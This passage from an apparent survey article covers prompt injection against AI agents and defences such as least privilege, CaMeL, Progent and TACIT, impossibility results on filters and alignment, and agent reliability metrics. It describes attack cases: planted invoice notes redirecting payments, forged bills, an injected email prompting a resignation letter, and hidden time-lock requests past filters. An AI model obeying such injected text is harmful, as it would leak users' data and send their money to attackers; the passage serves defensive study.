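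The tests also exaggerate some dangers, since a real attacker usually knows less about the agent than the competition's participants did. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single planted text, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Tests on finished products would come closer to estimating that. In July, Anthropic was still setting up a public bug bounty for Opus 5, and by November Reflection and other developers were sponsoring a three-week contest to attack agents as customers use them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind so far.

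## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even the best models and filters let some prompt injections through. Developers can limit what an agent is able to do, so that a successful injection does little damage. Ordinary software around the model has to enforce these limits, because text that fools the model could also make it ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

### The dangerous combination

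Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out. An attacker can email such an agent instructions to collect its user's private messages and forward them. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this theft, because the agent then can't access the messages, never sees the instructions or can't send the messages out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea by allowing an unsupervised agent only two of the three properties. It counts changing things as well as sending data, so it also covers an agent that an attacker could trick into making a payment. Meta says an email assistant could comply by reading messages only from trusted senders, working in a test environment with no real data, or sending email only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each restriction makes the assistant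 safer but less useful. An agent can also change properties during a session, for example by searching the web, then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Splitting the work among several agents doesn't necessarily remove the danger. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. One agent reads email, and the others check invoices, approve payments, make payments and coordinate the work. Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two, but they pass text to one another, so an instruction in an email can reach an agent that has private data and the power to act.

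Alhindi tested this with an email containing a genuine invoice and a note with instructions for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account. The attacker received no money during the test because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new one.

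### One invoice, three designs

The request "find the invoice in my mail and pay it" involves private data, untrusted content and the power to act, so the Rule of Two would require supervision. Suppose an attacker emails what looks like an invoice from a regular supplier, but with the attacker's account number and an instruction telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements.

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions its job requires. The agent can read the mailbox and make payments, but software outside the model refuses any attempt to send email or change a password. A login alone doesn't provide this protection, because valid credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out. Least privilege guarantees that an injection can't make the agent use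 a tool it doesn't have, so the agent can't email the bank statements to an attacker, though it can still pay the attacker.

Alhindi tested permission limits on banking and messaging tasks from AgentDojo, using a GPT-4o-mini agent. seL4, a small operating-system core, enforced the limits. Its security has been mathematically proven for certain configurations, but not for the one Alhindi used. Restricting the agent to the functions each task needed cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. The attacks that still succeeded all used permitted functions, and about half of them sent money to the attacker.

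In a second test, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The permissions stopped 73% of those attacks. Some attacks in the first test failed only because the model didn't follow the attacker's instructions, so the second test is a better measure of what the permissions guarantee. Both results are a best case, since Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's solution. Someone setting permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

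Another design, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes the steps: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and supplies the two values. The software passes them to the payment tool without showing them to the planner. The attacker's request to forward the bank statements has no effect, even if the agent has permission to send email, because the plan doesn't include forwarding anything.

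The machine-checked analysis in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms that an injection can't add an action to such a plan. But the attacker can still send the payment to the wrong account by influencing the values the reading model returns. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as protecting the control flow (which steps the agent takes) without guaranteeing the data flow (which values those steps use).

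CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds protection for the values. Based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it would handle the invoice like this:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the reading model extracts the account number, the interpreter stores it with a tag that records its origin. Values computed from it also carry the tag.
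4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which is a piece of code that someone wrote in advance.

A payment policy might accept an account number only if it came from the user or from the bank's list of saved payees. The attacker's account number came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user. If the tags and policies are correct, CaMeL guarantees that no untrusted value reaches a protected part of an action without approval. The payment can still be wrong. For example, a policy that accepts amounts from emails would let an attacker inflate the bill.

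Tagging data correctly is difficult. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak in which a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the mark, so CaMeL still treats it as public even though it now reveals something about the balance. The planning model would have to write such a program, so this leak matters most when the planner may be untrustworthy. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted.

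### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

In its original evaluation, CaMeL stopped every attack it was designed to stop and completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and adds that CaMeL made the models process and produce nearly three times as much text.

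Later tests confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness than earlier tests had. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL against their adaptive attacker, AutoDojo, on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
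| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the model. CaMeL eliminated a severe weakness with GPT-4o-mini, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it reduced task completion by 30 percentage points to lower an attack success rate that was already below 2%.

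The few successful attacks on CaMeL were all in the travel tasks, and some may not have been real successes. Garby and colleagues trace one from CaMeL's original evaluation to the scoring program, which counted an attack as successful when the agent merely quoted a hotel review.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on newly generated test cases. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5% compared with 17.5% for an undefended agent, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections from what the agent reads, had an attack success rate of 7.5% and completed 90% of tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably had only 40 cases, and CaMeL's advantage over PromptArmor may amount to two attacks. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that it doesn't have to recognise an attack to stop it, so attackers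 are much less likely to succeed by rewording one.

To find out why agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, Garby and colleagues ran it with and without its policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Without policies, it completed 67% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 37.5% with either model. Separating the models therefore lost fairly few tasks, and the policies caused most of the loss.

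Separation also stopped most of the attacks. Without policies, only one of 240 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.2 and four of 382 with MiMo-v2.5, and adding policies stopped them all. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attacker needed a tool that would never appear in the plan, so a separate planner could easily resist. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the other third, where changing a value could be enough. An operator who turned the policies off would have little protection against those attacks.

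*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, expects CaMeL to reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should help with tasks that fail because the planner writes a bad program, but they won't help when a policy forbids something the task requires. The second problem is the more likely reason that two different models fell to the same 37.5%. TypeGuard, a similar system, completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks with its policies turned off and eight with them on. Its developers concluded that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

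Someone also has to write the policies. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, because they would have had to write extensive policies for each area of work. When AgentDyn's developers ran CaMeL on the benchmark, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL didn't complete any tasks.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that keeps its checks on and loses much less usefulness. It practises on a simulated bank until its program runs without errors before acting on the real one. The planner can also approve an untrusted value in advance. For example, if the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, the planner can decide to accept the account number inside before anyone opens the file.

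With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Endorsement allowed these payments, which a strict policy would have blocked.

Endorsement accounts for only part of the improvement. Using Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of the tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it, and even the lower figure is well above CaMeL's result with other models. Randori may do better partly because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The comparison is also rough, because 16 tasks are too few for precise percentages.

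*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that checks an agent's program before it runs. The agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala. Secret data comes in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that would unwrap it or send the contents out. In 131 trials each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, many involving planted instructions or requests to reveal secrets, no secret reached the agent's output. Without the wrapper, secrets leaked in two trials with Claude and 11 with MiniMax.

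TACIT also blocked all but one of the attacks in AgentDojo. *LACUNA* (2026) reports that TACIT completed between 40% and 69% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of work. Odersky and colleagues consider this comparable to CaMeL. In simulated customer service, writing Scala slightly improved the agents' results, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them correct mistakes. The shared part of TACIT takes about 1,000 lines of code, and each of the two customer-service areas needed a few hundred more. A developer also needs a second model trusted to read the secrets.

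ROPE, another 2026 design, checks only where the sensitive parts of an action came from. In tests by Ma and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini, an agent using ROPE completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. The drop in completed tasks was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 36.7% to 25.0%. These results suggest that a narrower policy can preserve much of an agent's usefulness, but an independent test would be more convincing because several of the testers also developed ROPE.

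### Progent and the case for caution

Progent enforces least privilege in more detail than a list of permitted tools. It checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules, which could allow payments only to certain accounts, for example. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can update them as the agent works. People therefore don't have to write a policy for every task, but attackers can try to deceive the model. The Progent paper reports that the system cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

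Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in Progent, CaMeL and similar systems is premature, because most of the evidence comes from fixed lists of attacks, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong on such lists. Software that applies fixed rules should be harder to defeat than a model that judges text, but an attacker may still be able to cause harm with actions that the rules allow.

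They tested this argument on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule-writer. Their adaptive attack described the malicious action as a harmless step the user had already approved, to try to get the rule-writer to permit it. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
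| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one on average. The office tasks are no test of Progent, because the agent ignored the attacks there even without a defence. Without those tasks, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to about 26%, and each task required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

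This is encouraging but weak evidence for Progent. The researchers wrote one adaptive attack by hand and didn't refine it through trial and error. They suspect that its polite wording made the agent less likely to obey it, so the attack may have been poor. They also didn't try an attack that used only permitted actions, which they say is the next thing to test. They work for LaunchSafe, which is developing such security products, so they had no obvious reason to understate Progent's strength.

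AutoDojo, which refines its attacks, has since provided some of the missing evidence. Its success rate against Progent on AgentDojo ranged from 0.5% to 7.7% across five models, close to the rate for fixed attacks. Progent did worse on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed only 6.7% of its tasks without an attack, and 12.7% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded.

AutoDojo practised against a different rule-writing model from the one in the final test, so an attacker who knew the rules could do better than it did. The evidence now supports more confidence in these designs than in filters, but nobody has tested them as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the earlier defences.

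### What still gets through

An attacker can corrupt an answer without causing a forbidden action. Suppose a user asks for the best hotel in a city, and someone has planted a false review. The model that reads the reviews repeats the false claim in its summary, and the user books a bad hotel, even though no tool call broke a policy. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm from what the system is meant to prevent. This harm becomes more serious when nobody checks the answer before another person or program acts on it.

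Harm can also come from actions the agent is allowed to take. In one AutoDojo test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. The attacker had rewritten the bill to say that the payment destination had changed, without addressing the agent or giving it an obvious command. The injection filter PIGuard let the whole text through, and the agent paid the attacker. A data-flow policy could block the payment because the account number came from an untrusted file. But because the policy can't check whether the notice is true, it would also block a genuine change of bank details.

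Some tasks require the agent to choose its next step after reading untrusted text. Examples are "do everything on the to-do list at this web address" and "add this to my calendar if it's a meeting request". CaMeL's plan can't depend on what its tools return. FIDES, a data-flow system from Microsoft, lets the planner read untrusted content but then restricts what the agent may do. Neither lets the agent carry out a stranger's to-do list both freely and safely.

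A planner may undo the separation in order to complete its task. Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL, with its policies off, to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a program that translated each instruction in the file into a tool call. The attacker's text never reached the planner, but it could still determine the agent's actions. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem for these defences, because nobody has worked out which such tasks an agent can do securely.

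All these systems also depend on correctly labeling text as trusted or untrusted, and text that a user pastes in is usually mislabeled.

### Confirmation requests and narrower agents

When a policy would block a task, the agent can ask the user for approval. For the invoice, it could show the new account number and wait for the user to approve it. This lets the agent finish legitimate work, but people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading. Meta says a design that follows its rule can still fail, for example through a user "blindly confirming" a warning.

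Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that data-flow tracking should reduce how often agents ask for human approval. Many products ask before every important action, but an agent that tracks where its data came from needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. They also think earlier comparisons were unfair to these designs, because researchers counted a task as failed if the protected agent would have needed approval but let the unprotected agent take any action without asking. An operator who wouldn't allow that should compare how much each agent can do with the same number of approvals.

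The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES. It has access to the policies, so it can plan its work to avoid unnecessary approval requests. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than earlier designs, and it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

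That saves time, but a user who misses a malicious job in the email authorises it along with the other nine. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests in tests without attacks and assumed that the user would approve them, so their results show how often a person would have to decide but not how well that person would spot an attack.

The other defense is to give each agent a narrower job. Alhindi repaired the payment team by replacing the agent that read email with a simple program that doesn't use a language model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, supplier and total, and discards everything else. In 40 runs with the same malicious email, no part of the attacker's note reached any agent, and no supplier's account changed.

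This works because the team needs only a few predictable fields. A program like that couldn't summarise a customer's complaint, because a model has to read the text to do that. For such cases, Alhindi suggests that the developer remove access to private data or the power to act from any agent the text can reach. With the invoice, the agent could sensibly pay known suppliers at their saved accounts and leave any change of bank details to a person, who can confirm it with the supplier by phone.

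## Whether a complete solution is possible

CaMeL and similar designs assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model. The argument that this will always be true has four steps.

1. Instructions and data share one channel. The user's request and the attacker's email reach the model as a single sequence of tokens.
2. The model separates them by learned judgement. Training and role tags make it likelier to ignore the email's instructions, but no fixed rule stops it from following them.
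3. Nobody can test every input. An agent may read emails, shared documents, forums and any page on the web, and an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.
4. Attackers search for the exceptions. They need only one text that works, and they can start again after each repair.

If all four are true, some harmful text will always get past the model, and somebody will eventually find it. The one-channel step matters only for prompt injection. A jailbreaker is the user and is entitled to give instructions, so the model would have to judge whether the request is harmful even if every speaker had a separate channel.

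The best-known official warning that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director whose surname the agency withholds, wrote that this is because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the security non-profit OWASP called it an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

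Fogel's statement is about the present, while the NCSC and OpenAI make hedged predictions about the future. OpenAI also expects to keep reducing the real-world risk. Several groups of researchers have tried to prove that complete protection is impossible.

### What training leaves behind

Training makes bad behaviour rarer, but *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can still bring out any behaviour that training leaves with some probability. The paper treats a model as a mixture of two text generators, a well-behaved one and a badly behaved one that starts with a small weight, α. As the model processes a prompt, the weights shift towards whichever generator is more likely to produce that text. Each sentence typical of the bad generator multiplies that generator's odds by roughly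 e^β, where β measures how much the two generators differ.

Repeated multiplication soon overcomes a small starting weight. The number of sentences that guarantees bad behaviour is (1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4), where α is the bad generator's weight and ε is how closely the model must match that generator. If ε is 0.1 and β is 5, which is at the low end of the team's estimates for Meta's LLaMA models, four sentences are enough for a weight of one in a million and five for one in a billion. The attacker therefore needs one more sentence when training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer.

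In an experiment with a Llama 2 chat model, the model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the prediction, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. But nobody can extract a "bad generator" from a real model, so the researchers used a specially trained copy. The experiment covered personality and political opinions, but not help with dangerous tasks.

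Real models may not react to text as such a mixture would. Developers train them on hostile prompts, so text that seems to come from a bad author can make them more likely to refuse. The proof also covers only a model without classifiers or account limits, and it guarantees only that the model's next sentence will be bad. An attacker who wants an agent to finish a long operation needs much more than that. The theorem is still a good reason not to assume a behaviour has been safely removed just because it never appears in ordinary use.

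### What filters can't catch

Filters might stop what training misses, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why a filter that judges text by its meaning can't catch everything.

One argument that a complete solution is impossible comes from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being harmful. A filter therefore can't recognise every harmful program a model might write. But the theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. Antivirus software faces the same difficulty and is useful even though it misses some viruses.

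Another argument against a complete solution is that a model could hide forbidden answers in code. If the model can use any reversible code, and the user knows how to reverse it, any harmless-looking answer could encode a forbidden one. A filter that doesn't know the code must allow everything or nothing. This conclusion depends on a very strict standard, under which a weather report is forbidden if its reader might have a code that turns it into weapon instructions. In practice, the attacker usually has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that checks the whole conversation can detect that request. A provider can also block answers that its filter can't read.

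The remaining reason is that a user can split a harmful program into harmless parts and request each one separately. This is harder to dismiss, although the user needs to know how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat misuse as a security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. OpenAI and Anthropic now do this with their strongest models.

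Filters are also usually much smaller than the models they guard. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show how an attacker could exploit this difference with time-lock puzzles, which are messages that can't be opened without a set amount of computing. If such puzzles exist, an attacker can hide a request that a powerful model has time to uncover but a faster filter doesn't. Under this assumption, the paper proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

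Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented this as a result about every filter-based system, but the theorem shows only that models with this weakness exist. The researchers constructed one that opens the puzzle and obeys what it finds, and they conceded in 2025 that its behaviour might be "contrived". The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that an outside body's filter has to work on every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good answer for a regulator, but a developer has to protect only its own models and can train them not to obey hidden requests. Quanta Magazine also reports that much simpler disguises got past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, so the danger isn't purely theoretical.

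The proof about prompts doesn't hold for a filter that shares the model's computation, as activation classifiers do. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. Their second theorem, about filters on answers, applies even to filters more powerful than the model, but only when harm is difficult to recognise, as in a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. It doesn't rule out a filter that blocks answers whose harm is easy to recognise.

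A filter can also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if such a filter rewrites similar prompts similarly and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it can't make every prompt safe. A series of safe prompts can come ever closer to a prompt exactly at the limit of what is allowed, which doesn't count as safe. Because the filter leaves the safe prompts unchanged and must treat similar prompts similarly, it also leaves the prompt at the limit unchanged.

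This proof doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers, because they can block one prompt and pass a nearly identical one. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, filters on answers and human review. In their version for separate, countable prompts, a filter that makes everything safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. But a filter can do that without losing anything of value to the operator, by replacing every blocked prompt with the same harmless message.

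### Whether models can learn who is speaking

To resist prompt injection, a model mainly has to judge who wrote each piece of text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) calculates how accurately anyone could judge this from the model's internal activity. If half the text is trusted, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same patterns of activity and 1 when the patterns never overlap.

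Any overlap guarantees some errors, but there may be very few. A total variation distance of 0.998 would allow an error rate as low as one in 1,000, and the theorem doesn't rule out reaching that through training. Overlap is certain when text enters the model, because the word "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. In deeper layers, after tags and context have affected the representations, Pant and colleagues assume overlap but don't prove it.

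The main theorem rules out a very strict kind of security. This standard requires two untrusted texts with the same meaning to leave the probability of every privileged action exactly the same, so a change from one in a billion to two in a billion counts as a failure. Even a model that met this standard could fall for an injection, because the standard allows the meaning of untrusted text to affect what the agent does. The agent could still obey a polite injected request to forward the sales figures, for example.

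Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who used probes to study how models represent roles, distinguish two ways a model might resist an injection. It might detect that the text came from a web page and so has no authority, or it might match the text to attacks from its training. Detecting the source would also protect against new attacks, which matching mostly would not.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tested four models by putting the users' side of 200 real conversations under the tag for tool results. Across the models, the text still registered as the user's at 76% to 88%, and as a tool's at no more than 20%. The researchers then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, using the same command with different text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least as the user's to 70% when it registered most as the user's. The researchers could measure this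 "role confusion" before the model wrote anything.

The attacker's command never changed, so it can't explain the difference. The surrounding text may have influenced the agent in other ways, but the pattern also held among texts that made the same claim about their source. This is strong evidence that the models relied on cues an attacker can imitate. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger models may do better.

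In a note on *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Willison takes the findings as confirmation that models can't separate trusted from untrusted text. The paper itself predicts a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models "achieve genuine role perception", in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*. It leaves open whether better training or design could produce that perception.

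One candidate is *ASIDE* (2025), a design that represents the same word differently depending on whether software has labelled it as an instruction or as data. An attacker can't change that label by imitating the user's style. But the model still processes both kinds of text together, so it could learn to rely on style instead of the label. The software also has to know where each piece of text came from. Role probes could test the design by checking whether the model still represents imitation text as the user's.

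Real role perception would make agents more useful as well as safer. A model that relies on memorised attacks has to treat every request to upload a file as suspect, even one from its own user. However, role perception wouldn't stop jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker really is the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that it also wouldn't stop false data from misleading an agent.

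### Databases and fraud

SQL injection has a structural fix, the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command. David C says these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

The fix for SQL injection works because the programmer knows which part is the command and never wants the database to execute the rest. But an agent's user may want it to follow a manual or a to-do list that someone else wrote. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from the older "confused deputy" flaw, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix that flaw in an ordinary program.

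The SQL comparison works better for a whole system than for a model. CaMeL keeps the plan separate from the values it uses, much as a parameterised query does. It also has a similar limit to a parameterised query, which stops a visitor from deleting the database but will still store a false address.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams. Like AI agents, people rely on judgement to tell real instructions from false ones, and no training makes every employee immune to a forged email from the boss. Companies therefore limit the damage, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments. OpenAI's stated goal is an agent that users can trust like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". That is a high standard, but even such colleagues sometimes fall for scams.

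The fraud comparison understates the danger that one text can work against thousands of agents, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, in a way that human clerks don't. But a developer can also repair every copy at once. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker found that a planted email could make the Atlas agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the model against such attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

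### What the impossibility arguments leave open

A proof that some attack exists doesn't establish how hard it is to find. Anyone could in principle guess a long password, but passwords are useful because guessing takes too long. In the same way, an agent's security depends on how much work it takes to find a text that fools it. Wolf and colleagues' theorem bears most directly on this, since it implies that making a behaviour rarer adds little to the length of the attack. Yet jailbreaks have become much harder to find in some tests, such as the British institute's, where the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The theory therefore doesn't show that attacks must stay easy to find.

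A system can also be secure even if its model is not. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, for as long as it is processing that text. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was already allowed to do. Pant and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to systems in which separate software decides which actions to permit.

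This objection is strong for prompt injection, where most of the serious harm requires an action that software can block. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because the harm may lie in the answer itself. Software can't withhold a dangerous paragraph without judging what it means, which leads to the same problems that filters have. The provider can still limit who uses the model.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

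It is very likely that no agent that reads strangers' text and has real freedom to act on it can be made perfectly secure. The theorems don't prove this for every possible design, but the four-step argument is convincing without them. This is a modest claim, because it is equally true of people and would still hold if successful attacks became extremely rare.

For someone building an agent, a more useful answer is that the model alone cannot provide a complete solution. The evidence of role confusion supports this for current models, and it is the practical lesson of Pant and colleagues' theorem. Ball and colleagues' results warn against the opposite mistake of putting a weak filter around a model that will obey anything it can decipher. A developer needs both a resistant model and limits outside it.

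The claim that a complete solution won't come soon is a forecast, which none of these theorems can settle. In December 2025, OpenAI expected to be working on prompt injection "for years to come". Pant and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent in buffer overflows, attacks in which a computer runs an intruder's data as code. Researchers identified these in the 1970s, and containing them took roughly three decades of layered defences. But that history is a poor guide to the timing, because developers can retrain a model much faster than the software industry could replace its programs and processors. Prompt injection could stop being a serious problem for most agents within a few years even if nobody ever solves it perfectly.

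## How reliable agents are when nobody attacks them

An agent will get some tasks wrong even when nobody attacks it. Most benchmarks report an agent's average success rate, which measures its capability (whether it can do the tasks at all). Someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised also needs to know its reliability, which is how consistently it succeeds when it repeats a task or when small details change.

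### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When testers run an agent k times on the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k along with a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent must follow the company's rules while it talks to a customer played by a language model and changes records in a database. A program then compares the database with the correct version. The best agents of the time, including one that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail tasks, their chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs was below 25%.

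If every run succeeds with the same chance p and the runs are independent, pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. Pass@k is the useful figure when a program can recognise a correct result, as with a computer-checked proof, because failed attempts waste only computing time. For an agent that issues refunds, each run affects a real customer, so pass^k is more informative.

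The 43% figure is calculated as if every task were equally hard, but agents' successes cluster on certain tasks, much as attackers' do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual runs on only 1.6% of them.

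This clustering helps an operator who can work out which tasks the agent always gets right. But it also makes rerunning the agent a weak check, because an agent that misunderstands a task in the same way every time can give the same wrong answer on each run.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If any error ruins the result and nobody catches it, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

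Agents can do better than this because they repair some of their mistakes. If the agent in the example noticed and fixed nine out of ten errors, it would finish correctly about 90% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a newer model. The newer model was much better at changing its approach after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action.

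Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they needed. An agent can learn from a failed test or an error message that something is wrong. But when it misreads an instruction, it often gets no such signal, so it carries on and bases later steps on the mistake. Taking more steps then makes the mistake more serious without making the agent more likely to find it.

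Steps can also become harder when they are part of a longer task. In four experiments, Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had two open reasoning models work through the same problem at two lengths. The models did worse on the first steps when the task had twice as many steps, even though those first steps were the same in both versions. The longer lists of material in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the difference. An error rate measured on short tasks can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it will be on long ones, even before errors accumulate.

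### METR's time horizons

METR avoids counting steps by measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and, for most of them, averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on the tasks and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as human time rises:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success.

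A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a result that a program can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be.

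Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

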